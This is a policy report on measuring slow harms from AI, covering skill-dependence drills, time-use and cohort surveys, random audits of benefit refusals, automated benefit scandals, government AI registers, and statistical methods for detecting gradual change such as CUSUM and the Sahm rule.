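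Drills can make an office look less dependent on AI than it is. If managers announce the date, they can bring in extra staff and postpone difficult cases. Staff can cope for a day by letting work pile up, so a one-day drill is weak evidence of how they would cope for a month. Many of today's employees learned their jobs before AI, and the same drill may go much worse in 2035 after they have retired. A temporary shutdown also does not test what happens if the supplier goes out of business or doubles its price. To test that, an office needs to try moving its records and rules to another system. Hospitals and benefits offices cannot put people at risk to collect a statistic, so they may have to run drills in one department at a time or on copies of old cases.

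### When reliance is worth it

Relying on a good tool, such as a calculator, need not be harmful. If AI does a task better and is always available, losing the ability to do it alone may be worthwhile. Denton and colleagues worry about long-term harms but also list benefits, such as companionship and less mental strain.

The answer depends on what "worse off without it" means. Someone who loses a hearing aid hears no worse than before they had one, so they are reliant but not dependent in the harmful sense. A doctor who uses AI for five years and then detects less without it than she used to is worse off than if she had never started. Even then, the AI may be worth having. Average performance is:

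average = *p* × *W* + (1 − *p*) × *U*

Here *p* is the share of the time that AI is available, *W* is performance with it, and *U* is performance without it after a period of use. Assume that AI did cause the fall in the Polish study, so that *U* is 22.4 percent, compared with 28.4 percent before. If AI raises detection to 34.4 percent, the doctors do better on average than before as long as it is available more than half the time. If it raises detection only to 28.9 percent, it has to be available more than 92 percent of the time. The Norwegian trial detected no gain for experienced doctors while they used the AI. If there was none, they would have no benefit to offset any loss of skill.

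The average leaves out some things that matter. An outage affects every hospital that uses the system at once, so patients cannot go elsewhere. People also need skill to notice when the AI is wrong. Adults who let a skill lapse had it once, but a child who never learns to write an argument may find it harder to learn whatever builds on it. Agencies should measure performance both with and without AI, because either figure alone is misleading, but they don't need to decide whether a given trade-off is a good one.

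### Time diaries and usage logs

The largest official addition planned in the United States is a set of AI questions for the American Time Use Survey. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) published the proposal in July and took comments until 8 September. The questions should run for two years from January 2027, but in July the bureau still needed clearance from the White House budget office, according to FedScoop's *Labor seeks public feedback ahead of nationwide AI survey launch* (2026). The bureau wants to know whether people have used AI tools, for which tasks, how use differs between occupations and other groups, and how it relates to time spent on work, education, housework and leisure.

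For the American Time Use Survey, interviewers telephone one person aged 15 or over in each selected household and ask them to account for the previous day, hour by hour. The households are chosen from those that recently finished the Current Population Survey. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Supporting Statement for American Time Use Survey*, about 36 percent of the people selected take part, which gives roughly 8,500 interviews a year. The bureau allows up to five minutes of extra questions at the end.

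The survey has run since 2003, so it has two decades of data on how long people studied or socialised before chatbots existed. If teenagers who use AI spend less time on homework than teenagers did in 2015, the diaries should show it. They capture AI use itself less well. When activities overlap, the diary records only the main one (Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey Technical Note*), so someone who talks to a chatbot while cooking is recorded as cooking. Each respondent also describes only one day, so a person who confides in a chatbot one evening a week would have only a one in seven chance of describing that day.

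The bigger limit is that each person completes the diary only once. The U.S. Census Bureau's *American Time Use Survey (ATUS)* describes it as "a one-time only survey". If AI users in 2028 spend 20 fewer minutes a day with friends than other people do, researchers won't be able to tell from the diary whether they saw their friends more before they started using AI. The survey also leaves out children under 15 and does not test anyone's skills. Two years of interviews would cover about 17,000 people, so if 3 percent of them used chatbots mainly for company, researchers would have around 500 to study. Repeating the questions every few years would at least show whether the gap between users and other people was growing.

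AI companies' usage logs don't depend on people's memory. In the second fractions experiment, 37 people said they had not used the AI, but the logs showed that about six of them had sent it messages. Logs also show whether someone asked for an answer or an explanation, which a count of hours cannot. But they can make different kinds of work look alike. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that studies of chat logs tend to sort conversations into generic activities that many occupations share. Logs also cannot show what users could have done without AI. They would be most useful if linked, with permission, to a panel whose members also take tests, although the people most embarrassed by their conversations would be the least likely to agree.

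### A Framingham study for AI

Most of this evidence covers short periods. The fractions experiments lasted about 15 minutes, the ChatGPT trial lasted four weeks, and the Polish comparison covered three months before and three months after AI was introduced. Even the data on Chinese pupils cover at most 30 months. Heart disease once posed a similar problem, because it develops over decades and doctors mostly saw patients after the damage had occurred.

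In 1948 the US Public Health Service began a study in Framingham, Massachusetts. It enrolled 5,209 adults, most of them with no sign of heart disease, and examined them every two years. By 1961 enough of them had developed heart disease for the researchers to report that high blood pressure and high cholesterol had preceded it. The study later enrolled the participants' children and grandchildren. It succeeded largely because researchers had taken the same measurements, in the same way, from people who were still well.

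An AI study would have to recruit people soon, before they use AI heavily. Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Time at Work*, found that 55 percent of American workers still used AI for work less than once a month in the summer of 2026. These workers are probably not typical, so some of the baseline for adults will have to come from older records, such as the colonoscopy register. It is mostly too late to get a baseline for teenagers. In the Chinese county, use rose from almost nothing in 2022 to about 80 percent by June 2025. The best remaining baseline is children of six or seven, with a new group enrolled every few years.

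An adult who loses a skill scores lower than before, but a child's scores normally rise every year, so harm would appear as slower progress. Researchers would therefore have to compare 12-year-olds in 2032 with 12-year-olds in 2036 who had used AI from an earlier age. Parents would have to consent for their children at first, and the children would need to decide for themselves when they grew up.

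In 2027 the U.S. Bureau of Labor Statistics will begin interviewing a new group for its National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, which follows the same people for decades. The Foundation for American Innovation has suggested AI questions for it, covering how often people use AI, what their school or employer allows and how they expect it to affect their job prospects. These questions would be a useful start, but they would not detect lost skills or growing loneliness. The new group will also exclude people already in mid-career, who would need to be surveyed separately.

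Links to school and health records would let researchers follow people who stop answering surveys. The Chinese study shows how much records can add to a single survey, which 96 percent of the pupils answered, because it also used marks that schools already held. But the education bureau supplied earlier marks only from each pupil's current school, so the researchers had three years of data for a twelfth-grader and one for a seventh-grader. A study that obtained permission for the links at the start could keep each pupil's whole history.

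School and health records are not enough on their own. Schools may start to allow AI in exams, and later marks would then not be comparable with earlier ones. Health records show treatment for depression or anxiety only among people who seek it. If lonely people confided in chatbots instead of seeing a doctor, recorded cases could fall even as more people suffered. The study would therefore need its own tests, and would need to ask every participant about loneliness.

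Those questions also have to stay meaningful as products change. Blood pressure meant the same thing in 1948 as in 1998, but a question about "chatbots" may mean little by 2040. Even the technology's name can change within weeks, as it did when the Census Bureau switched from "Artificial Intelligence" to "Super Intelligence". It is safer to ask what people do, with questions like "In the past week, did you write a letter or report without help from a person or a machine?", which should still make sense in twenty years. Interviewers could add a few questions about current products and replace them as needed without changing the core questions.

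The tests should stay the same too, which means keeping them secret, because AI systems could otherwise learn the answers and pass them on. Supervisors would also have to watch people take them. Liu and colleagues could only ask their online participants not to use other AI, and such requests will become less reliable as AI spreads into phones and glasses. Supervised testing is expensive, so it may make sense to test everyone every four or five years and send out questionnaires in between.

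## Degraded services: checking decisions as well as speed

AI can harm people who never use it if a public office uses it to decide their claims. The office can use its own systems to measure waits, unanswered calls and appeals, which show whether its service has become slower, harder to reach or harder to challenge. Accuracy is more difficult to measure because a wrong refusal looks the same as a right one in the files until somebody checks it.

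The table shows an invented benefits office that decides 100,000 claims a year, before and after it starts using AI.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 30 days | 12 days |
| Cost per claim | $80 | $45 |
| Claims refused | 30,000 | 35,000 |
| Successful appeals | 600 | 500 |
| Wrong refusals | 2,400 | 4,900 |

The office is faster and cheaper, pays out less in benefits and loses fewer appeals. It also wrongly refuses twice as many people, but it cannot work out that figure, shown in the last row, from its own records.

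Official measures of speed can leave out refusals. The US Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps poor households buy food, must pay most eligible applicants within 30 days. According to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Briefing Book 2026* (2026), the official timeliness rate covers only approved applications, so a state could take months to refuse people without affecting the rate. Accuracy figures can also miss poor access to staff. Applicants usually have to complete an interview, and many struggle to reach a caseworker. According to FRAC (2026), a group that campaigns against hunger, when a state refuses someone who couldn't get through, officials count the refusal as proper and give the reason as "failure to complete interview".

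### Re-investigating finished cases

The most reliable way to find wrong refusals is to reinvestigate a random sample of finished cases. American unemployment insurance has done this for decades, using a procedure described in the U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement Methodology and Program Description*. Each week, every state randomly samples its latest payments and refusals. Trained investigators reinvestigate each case, seeking information from the claimant, employers and others instead of relying on the file. If they find an error, they record its cause, who was responsible and what each side had done beforehand. The department weights the results to estimate error rates for all the state's decisions.

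Most states check at least 480 unemployment insurance payments a year, and the ten smallest check at least 360. They also check 150 refusals based on the claimant's past pay, 150 based on why the job ended, and 150 based on later matters such as not looking for work. The samples are random, so they include people who never complained. The payment audits go back to 1988 and the refusal audits to 2001. Both are still running, and the U.S. Department of Labor's *Unemployment Insurance Program Letter No. 01-26* (2025) gives states instructions for completing the 2025 samples.

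The audits found that between 9 and 19 percent of refusals over ten years were wrong, according to *Workers Denied* (O'Rourke, 2025), an analysis for the National Employment Law Project, which campaigns for workers' rights. In 2023, 11 percent of refusals based on past pay were wrong nationally, compared with 26 percent in California and 35 percent in Georgia. Incorrect wage records accounted for 98 percent of the errors auditors found in those Georgia refusals. In a separate sample of claims Georgia had paid, the wage records were right only half the time. An AI system that relied on the same records would repeat the mistakes, however well it applied the rules.

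Audits of refusals are weaker than audits of payments. In the 2024 results, investigators did not interview the claimant in 19 percent of payment cases and in 41 to 56 percent of refusals, depending on the kind of refusal. They may therefore miss mistakes that only the refused person could explain. Investigators also check only the stated reason for refusal and do not follow the claimant's later benefit history. Their forms record how people filed their claims but have no field for whether software made or recommended the decision. If a state automated its refusals and its error rate rose, the audit data would not show whether the software was responsible.

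### How many cases to check

The precision of an audit depends mainly on how many cases investigators check:

margin of error ≈ 1.96 × √(*p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

*p* is the error rate in the sample and *n* is the number of cases. If investigators check 900 refusals and find that 10 percent are wrong, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.1 × 0.9 / 900), or about 2 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 8 and 12 percent. The margin is almost the same whether the agency refused 20,000 people or 2 million, so a large country needs to check only slightly more cases than a small one to get the same precision.

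With 150 cases and the same error rate, the margin of error is nearly 5 points. Georgia's 35 percent came from 146 cases and has a margin of about 8 points. That sample is large enough to show that Georgia did worse than the country as a whole, but not that it did worse than California.

Small samples are a particular problem when only some decisions involve AI. If AI is used in a tenth of an agency's refusals, a random sample of 900 refusals will include only about 90 of those, with a margin of error of about 6 points. The agency would do better to sample refusals made with and without AI separately. Halving the margin of error takes four times as many investigations.

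### When money depends on the audit

SNAP also audits finished cases, but its history shows the risk of having states check their own decisions. States review about 50,000 cases a year, and federal staff recheck about half of them, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *SNAP Quality Control*. The Code of Federal Regulations' *7 CFR Part 275 Subpart C* (2023) requires each state to draw one sample of households receiving benefits and another of "negative" cases, which include refusals and terminations. The West Virginia Office of Inspector General's *February 2026 Report* (2026) lists 80 reviews of active cases and 60 of negative ones that month. Nine of the 80 were incomplete because the recipient or someone else did not cooperate.

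The sample of active cases produces the payment error rate:

payment error rate = total of over- and underpayments / total benefits paid

If a household should receive $300, paying it either $400 or $200 counts as a $100 error. Reviewers ignore differences of up to $58 if the household was eligible. For years the federal government gave bonuses to states with low or much improved error rates and could penalise states with high ones.

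Some states found it easier to change the reviews than to improve their decisions. In 2015 the US Department of Agriculture's Office of Inspector General published an audit of eight states. Seven had hired consultants, and their error rates fell by an average of 55 percent from the year before hiring them to the year after. Wisconsin's fell from 7.38 to 1.11 percent. The consultants taught reviewers to recheck only the cases with errors. After finding an overpayment, one reviewer reduced the error by helping the household identify prescription costs it had never reported.

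The agency that runs SNAP objected that the auditors had not documented other reasons why the rates might have fallen. States may also have hired consultants after an unusually bad year, in which case their rates would have tended to improve anyway, much like the earnings of LaLonde's trainees. But the auditors had the consultants' written advice, and Wisconsin later admitted to biased reviews. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Wisconsin Department of Health Services Agrees to Pay Nearly $7 Million*, the state's reviewers asked leading questions and discouraged recipients from cooperating so that they could drop cases with errors. By August 2021 the government had recovered more than $67 million in nine settlements, according to the law firm Constantine Cannon (2021).

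The cheating also damaged the statistics. The agriculture department published no national error rate for 2015 or 2016. The rate rose from 3.2 percent in 2013 to 6.3 percent in 2017, and nobody can say how much of the increase came from worse decisions and how much from more honest reviews.

A National Academy panel warned of the conflict of interest in 1987 and recommended that only federal staff carry out the reviews. The auditors made a similar recommendation in 2015, but states still do the first review, and their financial stake in the results is now much larger. USDA (2026) put the national payment error rate for 2025 at 10.62 percent. From October 2027, most states with rates of 6 percent or more will have to pay between 5 and 15 percent of their residents' benefits. Corinth (2026), in *Paying for Payment Errors*, calculates that a 15 percent share would cost California $1.9 billion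 a year.

This rate does not count wrong refusals, because a refused household receives no payment. Critics say that states can therefore lower their rate by turning away eligible people. Corinth, an economist at the American Enterprise Institute, shows that this works only if those people's payments would have a higher error rate than the state's. Suppose a state pays $100 million in benefits with $10 million of errors, a rate of 10 percent. Enrolling households that receive $1 million with $50,000 of errors lowers the rate to 9.95 percent, but if those households' errors come to $200,000, the rate rises to 10.1 percent. A state can therefore lower its rate by enrolling people whose circumstances are easy to verify and avoiding those with irregular pay or complicated households.

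The number of households receiving SNAP fell by 9.9 percent between June 2025 and April 2026. Corinth found that the fall was no larger in states with stronger reasons to cut their error rates. This is evidence against the simplest version of the critics' argument, but the comparison would not detect a response to the new law that was similar in all states.

The sample of negative cases should show whether refusals have become less accurate, but the published figure combines several kinds of mistake. In 2024 the national "case and procedural error rate" was 43.81 percent, ranging from 7 percent in South Dakota to 82 percent in Georgia, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025). The rate includes correct refusals with late or unclear letters, although FRAC treats it as the share of people whom states wrongly refused or cut off. It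 could therefore fall while a state's decisions got worse, if the state's letters improved. States' own figures put the rate at about 36 percent for October 2025 to February 2026, according to the North Carolina health department's *State-Reported Case and Procedural Error Rate Summary* (2026), but this may or may not mean fewer wrong refusals. Publishing wrong decisions separately from faulty letters would show which had changed.

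States also have less reason to care about this rate. According to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *SNAP Error Rates*, they face no comparable penalty for refusing eligible people, and in 2018 Congress abolished the bonuses that had rewarded accurate refusals.

### What appeals leave out

Counting appeals costs less than running audits, but most wrongly refused people never appeal. Suppose an agency refuses 100,000 claims and 10 percent of the refusals are wrong. If 5 percent of the refused people appeal and half of them win, appeals reveal only 2,500 of the 10,000 errors. The success rate of appeals also overstates the error rate, at 50 percent instead of 10, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal.

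The number of appeals an agency loses can fall even as it makes more errors. If the agency's errors doubled to 20,000, but a confusing new form cut appeals to 2 percent of refusals, it would lose about 1,000 appeals instead of 2,500, which a minister could present as a 60 percent improvement.

Private health insurance in the United States has the same problem. Insurers often require doctors to get approval before a treatment, and a 2024 federal rule made many insurers publish how often they refuse and how quickly they respond. The first figures were due by March 2026, according to *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain*, by the health research organisation KFF. MedCity News' *Insurers Denied 12%-18% of Prior Authorization Requests in 2025* (2026) covers 14 insurers with about 71 million members. They refused 12 percent of standard requests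 in private Medicare plans, 14 percent in Medicaid plans and 18 percent in plans sold on the federal marketplace. The typical response took about a day.

These figures show that insurers answer quickly, but not whether they answer correctly. Insurers do not have to report their reasons for refusing, so outsiders cannot check whether the decisions follow the insurers' own coverage rules (Becker's Hospital Review's *Public prior authorization data short on insight*). Patients rarely appeal, but when they do, insurers reverse 67 percent of refusals in Medicare plans, 47 percent in Medicaid plans and 43 percent in marketplace plans, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Payers ranked by prior authorization denial rates*. The reversals show that many of the challenged refusals were wrong or poorly documented, but they are little evidence about the refusals that nobody challenged.

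Even the refusal rates are hard to compare because insurers publish percentages without the number of requests. An insurer that requires approval for 1,000 treatments and refuses 100 has a lower rate than one that requires it for 200 and refuses 40, although it turns away more patients. The rule also doesn't require insurers to say whether they used software in a decision. Regulators could fill these gaps by having independent doctors re-examine a random sample of refusals, including those that patients accepted.

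Public reports of AI failures are no better than appeals as a measure. *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) compared countries from 2016 to 2024 and found fewer publicly recorded AI failures where governments were more digitised. Niu suggests that such governments absorb mistakes internally before outsiders notice them. But they may just make fewer mistakes, and a count of published incidents cannot distinguish the two explanations.

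### Three failures that took years to find

Three governments have made automated or partly automated accusations against large numbers of benefit claimants. In each case, the responsible agency held information that could have exposed the problem much earlier. None of the systems was advanced, and only the Dutch one learned from data.

Australia's Robodebt scheme began at full scale in July 2016. It compared the income that people had reported to the welfare agency each fortnight with yearly totals from the tax office. If someone did not explain a difference, the system spread the yearly total evenly over 26 fortnights and calculated a debt. A student who earned $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then claimed benefits for the other half while earning nothing, would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight and to have failed to report $13,000 of income while on benefits.

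The agency had the power to ask employers and banks for records that could have shown when people were paid, but it left claimants to find the evidence themselves. The government's own lawyers had questioned the method in late 2014, and from March 2017 members of the appeals tribunal ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, and the government neither challenged them in court nor changed the scheme. It stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, more than three years after the launch, as it was about to lose a court case. A judge later found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

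In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS, which could accuse claimants of fraud without staff reviewing the case. It flagged mismatches between employers' and claimants' records, and sometimes spread earnings evenly over weeks, as Robodebt did over fortnights. It often sent questions to online accounts that people no longer checked, and treated a failure to reply as evidence of fraud. The penalty could be four times the disputed benefits.

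The agency held all of these findings, along with the results of appeals. It stopped the fully automated accusations in August 2015, after nearly two years and a lawsuit, and finished reviewing them in 2017. It reversed 85 percent of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone. If staff had checked 50 of these at random in the first month, they would have found about 42 errors. The agency also reversed 44 percent of the 22,589 findings in which staff had taken part, so staff involvement had not made the process reliable. Federal audits were running in Michigan throughout, but they sample current payments and refusals, so they probably did not cover most demands that people repay past benefits.

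In the Netherlands, the tax authority accused tens of thousands of parents of wrongly claiming childcare allowance. It often demanded back a whole year's money over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution. From 2013 it used a model trained on past cases to choose which applications staff should examine. For part of that time, the model's inputs included whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. The authority held the risk scores and the results of its investigations, so it could have checked whether the model singled out foreign parents and how often the applications it flagged contained wrongful claims. But parents who asked for their files received pages that officials had blacked out.

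Counting successful appeals would not have exposed the problem, because until October 2019 the highest administrative court accepted that the law required full repayment. The national ombudsman criticised the authority's treatment of one group of families in August 2017, and one of the authority's lawyers advised that year that it should compensate them. Parliament's inquiry established the scale of the problem only in December 2020, about seven years after the model came into use, and the government resigned the following month. Statistics Netherlands later linked the list of affected parents to child protection records and counted 1,115 children removed from home between 2015 and 2020. That count has no comparison group, so it doesn't show how many removals the debts caused.

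Random audits would have helped in all three countries if they had covered demands for repayment as well as payments and refusals. But auditors judge decisions against the rules they are given. The American unemployment audits, for example, apply each state's law and official written policy. Auditors who followed the Dutch authority's interpretation of the law would have marked many of the harshest decisions as correct. An audit team therefore needs lawyers to question the policy as well as investigators to check the facts.

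### What government AI registers record

A government AI register lists the AI systems that public bodies use and what they use them for. A 2024 report counted 69 active registers and similar collections worldwide. *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories* (Das, Vashistha and colleagues, 2026) covers all 6,454 entries in the lists that the US government released for 2023, 2024 and 2025. The number of entries per year rose from 710 in 2023 to 3,611 in 2025.

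The lists don't reliably show what happened to a particular system. Entries have no permanent identifier, and the 2024 file had no identifiers at all. Das and colleagues had to match systems by comparing titles, descriptions and offices. They linked 1,332 uses between 2024 and 2025, but only 150 across all three years. The agency may have closed an unmatched system or renamed it.

Agencies also decide how serious each use is, which determines the questions they must answer. Of 272 matched uses that agencies classified in 2024 as affecting people's rights or safety, 44 were outside the equivalent "high-impact" category in 2025, so agencies no longer had to report impact assessments, monitoring or appeals for them. Agencies moved 28 of the 44 straight to the ordinary category and gave no explanation for 18 of those. The 2025 questionnaire also dropped a question about whether the AI could act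 without direct human involvement, which would have helped identify systems like Michigan's.

Missing answers can come mostly from one department. About 45 percent of the high-impact systems in use in 2025 had no answer on potential impacts, and the Department of Veterans Affairs accounted for 94 of the 102 blanks. The department has since completed its answers on managing risk for most of its systems and moved the others to categories that do not require those answers. Widely used commercial tools are even harder to track. In 2025, 37 of 45 agencies said they used Microsoft's Copilot, but the separate file for commercial tools does not record what data the tools handle or who checks their output.

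Even less is known about public-sector algorithms in Latin America. Galdon Clavell and Magaard report that there is little or no public information on who runs them or how well they work. One national child-welfare system there scored 3.9 million children for risk. Eticas audited the system and found that in practice it mostly detected poverty. It delivered the audit report in March 2020, but nobody released it.

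### Joining a register to case outcomes

A register can show that an agency uses AI to assess claims, but not whether the claims are assessed correctly. To find out, the agency would have to connect the register to its case files. Each case file would need to record the system's permanent identifier, the software version, its recommendation, and whether staff followed it. Audit and appeal files would use the same number as the case file. An analyst could then calculate error rates, waiting times and successful appeals for every listed system, and see whether they changed after an update.

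Recording the recommendation separately from the final decision is important because it shows whether staff catch errors. If staff accept 99 percent of recommended refusals and auditors find that 12 percent of them are wrong, the staff's review is catching few of the errors. If the agency stored only the final decision, nobody could see this from its records, and the agency could still truthfully state in the register that a person makes every decision.

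An office may use the software mainly on claims it already suspects, so a higher error rate with AI would not prove that AI caused the errors. A staged rollout in random order would make the comparison fair. Auditors should reach their own conclusion before they see the software's, since they may otherwise defer to it. They should not use the same system for the audit.

Some agencies use AI to choose which decisions to check. Das and colleagues describe models at the US Social Security Administration that flag disability decisions, including refusals, with a high likelihood of error. Checking flagged cases probably finds more mistakes per case than checking random ones, but it cannot show how many mistakes there are overall, and it will keep missing any kind of mistake the model has not learned to recognise. Agencies that use such models should still check some cases chosen at random.

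## Telling a slow change from noise and deciding when to act

If auditors check 900 random refusals every quarter, the share they find to be mistaken will rise and fall even when the office's accuracy hasn't changed. An agency watching for a slow harm therefore has to decide how large a rise to treat as real, and then what to do about it.

### The smallest change a source can show

The minimum detectable change is the smallest change that analysts can reliably tell from chance using a data source of a given size. Suppose an agency measures unemployment in an occupation in two years, with a fresh random sample of *n* people each time. If the true rate is *p*, the estimate from one sample will typically be off by about its standard error, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Both estimates can be off, so the standard error of the difference between them is larger, at √(2*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

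By convention, the agency treats a change as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors, because chance alone produces a gap that large only 5 percent of the time. But a true change of exactly 1.96 standard errors would fall short of that line in half of all samples. To catch a change four times out of five, the agency needs it to be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Adding the two numbers gives:

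minimum detectable change ≈ 2.8 × √(2 × *p* × (1 − *p*) / *n*)

The table applies this to an unemployment rate of 5 percent that a slow harm is raising by half a point a year.

| People in each sample | Smallest detectable change | Wait before it shows |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 3.9 points | Nearly 8 years |
| 5,000 | 1.2 points | About 2½ years |
| 50,000 | 0.39 points | About 9 months |
| 500,000 | 0.12 points | About 3 months |

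The answer in the top row is slightly too low because the formula uses 5 percent for both years, and a higher rate in the second year would vary more. Allowing for that raises the answer to about 4.6 points, or nine years.

According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, each respondent to the Current Population Survey now represents about 3,500 people, up from 2,100 twenty years ago. An occupation with 500 respondents therefore has about 1.75 million people. Twenty years ago, the survey would have reached about 830 people in an occupation that size, enough to detect a change of 3 points. Small samples may be one reason researchers using this survey disagree about AI. Goldschlag lists one study that found little difference in employment between more and less exposed occupations, and another that found lower employment, higher unemployment and shorter hours in the exposed ones.

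Half a million records would come from a payroll system, which can't show who is looking for work, so an agency would have to track something like the share of people with no earnings. If that share is 25 percent, the smallest detectable change is 0.24 points, which would take about six months to accumulate. Even with the three-quarter lag in the Census Bureau's payroll statistics, the agency would detect the change in little more than a year.

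Real surveys depart from the formula. Interviewers visit groups of neighbouring homes to save travel, and neighbours tend to be in similar circumstances. If this doubles the variance, the detectable change in the top row rises to 5.5 points. Payroll records have the same problem, since one closure can remove hundreds of jobs. Questioning the same people twice helps, because each person's circumstances carry over. If the answers in the two rounds have a correlation of 0.3, the detectable change shrinks by about a sixth. But the Current Population Survey replaces every household within 16 months, so this is little help in detecting a harm that takes eight years to show.

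Adding a comparison group makes a change harder to detect. If an agency wants to know whether unemployment rose more in an exposed occupation than in a similar one, it has to compare four estimates, each with its own sampling error, and the smallest change it can detect grows by about 40 percent. A large sample also does not remove non-response bias, so a change in who answers can look like a change in the economy.

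### False alarms

An agency tracking AI would watch many occupations at once. If it tests 100 independent series at the 5 percent level and none has really changed, it will still get about five false alarms, or about 20 a year if it tests every quarter.

Suppose 10 of the 100 occupations are losing work, and the test has an 80 percent chance of detecting each decline. The agency will get about 8 true alarms and 4.5 false ones (5 percent of the other 90). More than a third of its warnings will be wrong, and it won't be able to tell which ones from the test results.

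The agency could require stronger evidence from each series by testing at 0.05 percent instead of 5 percent. That would leave only a 5 percent chance of any false alarm among 100 series with no real change. But the 2.8 in the formula would rise to 4.3, so an occupation with 500 respondents would need a change of 6 points to stand out. The agency could instead wait for a second independent sample to confirm each alarm. A series with no real change would produce two false alarms in a row only about once in 400 tries, but waiting would give any real harm longer to grow.

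Real series are also not independent. A recession raises unemployment in most occupations at once, so an agency could get 60 alarms in one quarter from a single cause. Comparing exposed occupations with less exposed ones removes much of this shared movement but reduces precision, as already described.

### Adding up small signs

A harm that grows slowly may never produce one startling quarter, but it will produce many slightly bad ones. The cumulative sum, a method that factories have used since the 1950s to notice machines drifting out of adjustment, adds these up:

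*S*(*t*) = max(0, *S*(*t* − 1) + *x*(*t*) − *k*)

Here *x*(*t*) is how far the latest figure is above its baseline, and *k* is an allowance subtracted each time so that small fluctuations don't add up. The total, *S*, can't fall below zero, so a long run of good quarters doesn't hide a later problem. The agency raises an alarm when *S* passes a limit, *h*.

At the office whose auditors check 900 refusals a quarter, the baseline error rate is 10 percent and the standard error is 1 point. The agency sets *k* at 0.5 points and *h* at 4.

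| Quarter | Wrong refusals | *x*(*t*) | *S*(*t*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 11.3% | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 10.2% | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 11.6% | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 11.1% | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| 6 | 11.7% | 1.7 | 3.4 |
| 7 | 10.9% | 0.9 | 3.8 |
| 8 | 11.4% | 1.4 | 4.7 (alarm) |

No quarter is more than 1.96 points above the baseline, so a manager who tested each quarter separately would have found nothing unusual in two years.

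With these settings, and if the sampling errors are independent, an office whose error rate has not changed will trigger a false alarm about once in 336 quarters, while a lasting 1-point rise will trigger an alarm after about eight quarters on average. A quarter-by-quarter test with the same false alarm rate would take about 25 quarters, or more than six years, to detect that rise. Raising *h* to 5 cuts false alarms to about one in 930 quarters but delays detection to about ten quarters.

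The method depends heavily on the baseline. If the office's true error rate before the change was 10.5 percent instead of 10, false alarms would occur about once in 27 quarters. An agency that measured the baseline in a single quarter could easily be wrong by that much. The agency needs several years of audits from before the office started using the AI, or at least a much larger first sample.

### Why recession alarms miss slow harm

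The Sahm rule is the best-known automatic warning in American labour statistics. It signals a recession when the three-month average of national unemployment is at least half a point above its lowest level in the previous 12 months. Claudia Sahm, then an economist at the Federal Reserve, designed it in 2019 to start payments quickly. In *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals*, she proposed an automatic lump sum to everyone, regardless of income, costing 0.7 percent of national output. The Hamilton Project, the policy group that published the plan, estimated that this would offset about half of the slowdown in consumer spending.

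The rule works well for recessions because unemployment usually jumps during them. It performs badly on a gradual rise, such as a climb of 0.4 points a year from 4 percent, because the low point it uses for comparison rises too.

| Years since the start | Unemployment | Rise over the past 12 months | Rise since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 4.8% | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 6.0% | 0.4 | 2.0 |
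| 10 | 8.0% | 0.4 | 4.0 |

The Sahm rule never fires, although unemployment has doubled. An alarm set at half a point above the starting level would have gone off after 15 months. Real monthly figures fluctuate, so a rise this close to the rule's limit would probably trigger it by chance at some point. A rise of 0.2 points a year would be much less likely to trigger it, but would still add 2 points in a decade.

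Something like this may have happened recently. Fortune (2025) reported a Sahm reading of 0.43 for November 2025, with unemployment at 4.6 percent. The three-month average used in that reading had no October figure because of the government shutdown. Employ America's *It Wasn't a Recession* (2026) describes unemployment rising by about a percentage point without the usual signs of recession. Employment rose in most prime-age groups, and the weakness was concentrated among people aged 16 to 29.

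That episode also shows the weakness of a fixed baseline. Part of the rise came from more people aged 30 to 64 joining the labour force, which is not a harm. As the population ages or people's habits change, the baseline becomes a worse guide to what is normal. It makes sense to publish both measures, along with the gap between exposed and less exposed occupations, because a general change in the labour force would affect that gap less.

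Existing law also uses a moving baseline. The federal Extended Benefits programme gives up to 13 or 20 extra weeks of unemployment benefits in states with high unemployment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance*. One of its triggers requires at least 5 percent of a state's insured workers to be claiming benefits, and that share to be at least 20 percent higher than in the same weeks of the previous two years. If the share rose by 0.4 points a year, from 4.2 to 4.6 to 5 percent, it would be only 9 percent higher than one year earlier and 19 percent higher than two years earlier, so this trigger would stay off.

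### Proposals to make support automatic

In July 2025 a group of senators proposed replacing these triggers with a combination of a moving baseline and fixed levels. According to the *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act of 2025 Section-by-Section Summary* (2025) from Senator Bennet's office, thirteen extra weeks of benefits would start if national unemployment rose half a percentage point above its 12-month low, as in the Sahm rule, or if the state or national rate reached 5.5 percent. The extension would grow to 26 weeks at 6.5 percent, 39 at 7.5 and 52 at 8.5. The bill would also drop the comparison with the previous two years.

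A slow rise would eventually reach the fixed levels. In the example above, unemployment would pass 5.5 percent after three years and nine months. The bill was not about AI, but it would have helped some of the people AI may affect first. It included an allowance of $250 a week for people outside ordinary unemployment insurance, such as the self-employed and first-time job seekers.

The U.S. Senate's *Unemployment Insurance Modernization and Recession Readiness Act* (2025) would switch off the half-point trigger only once unemployment had fallen for two months in a row, was below 5.5 percent, and was less than 1.5 points above its level when the trigger switched on. This guards against noise, because a single good month could not end the extra benefits.

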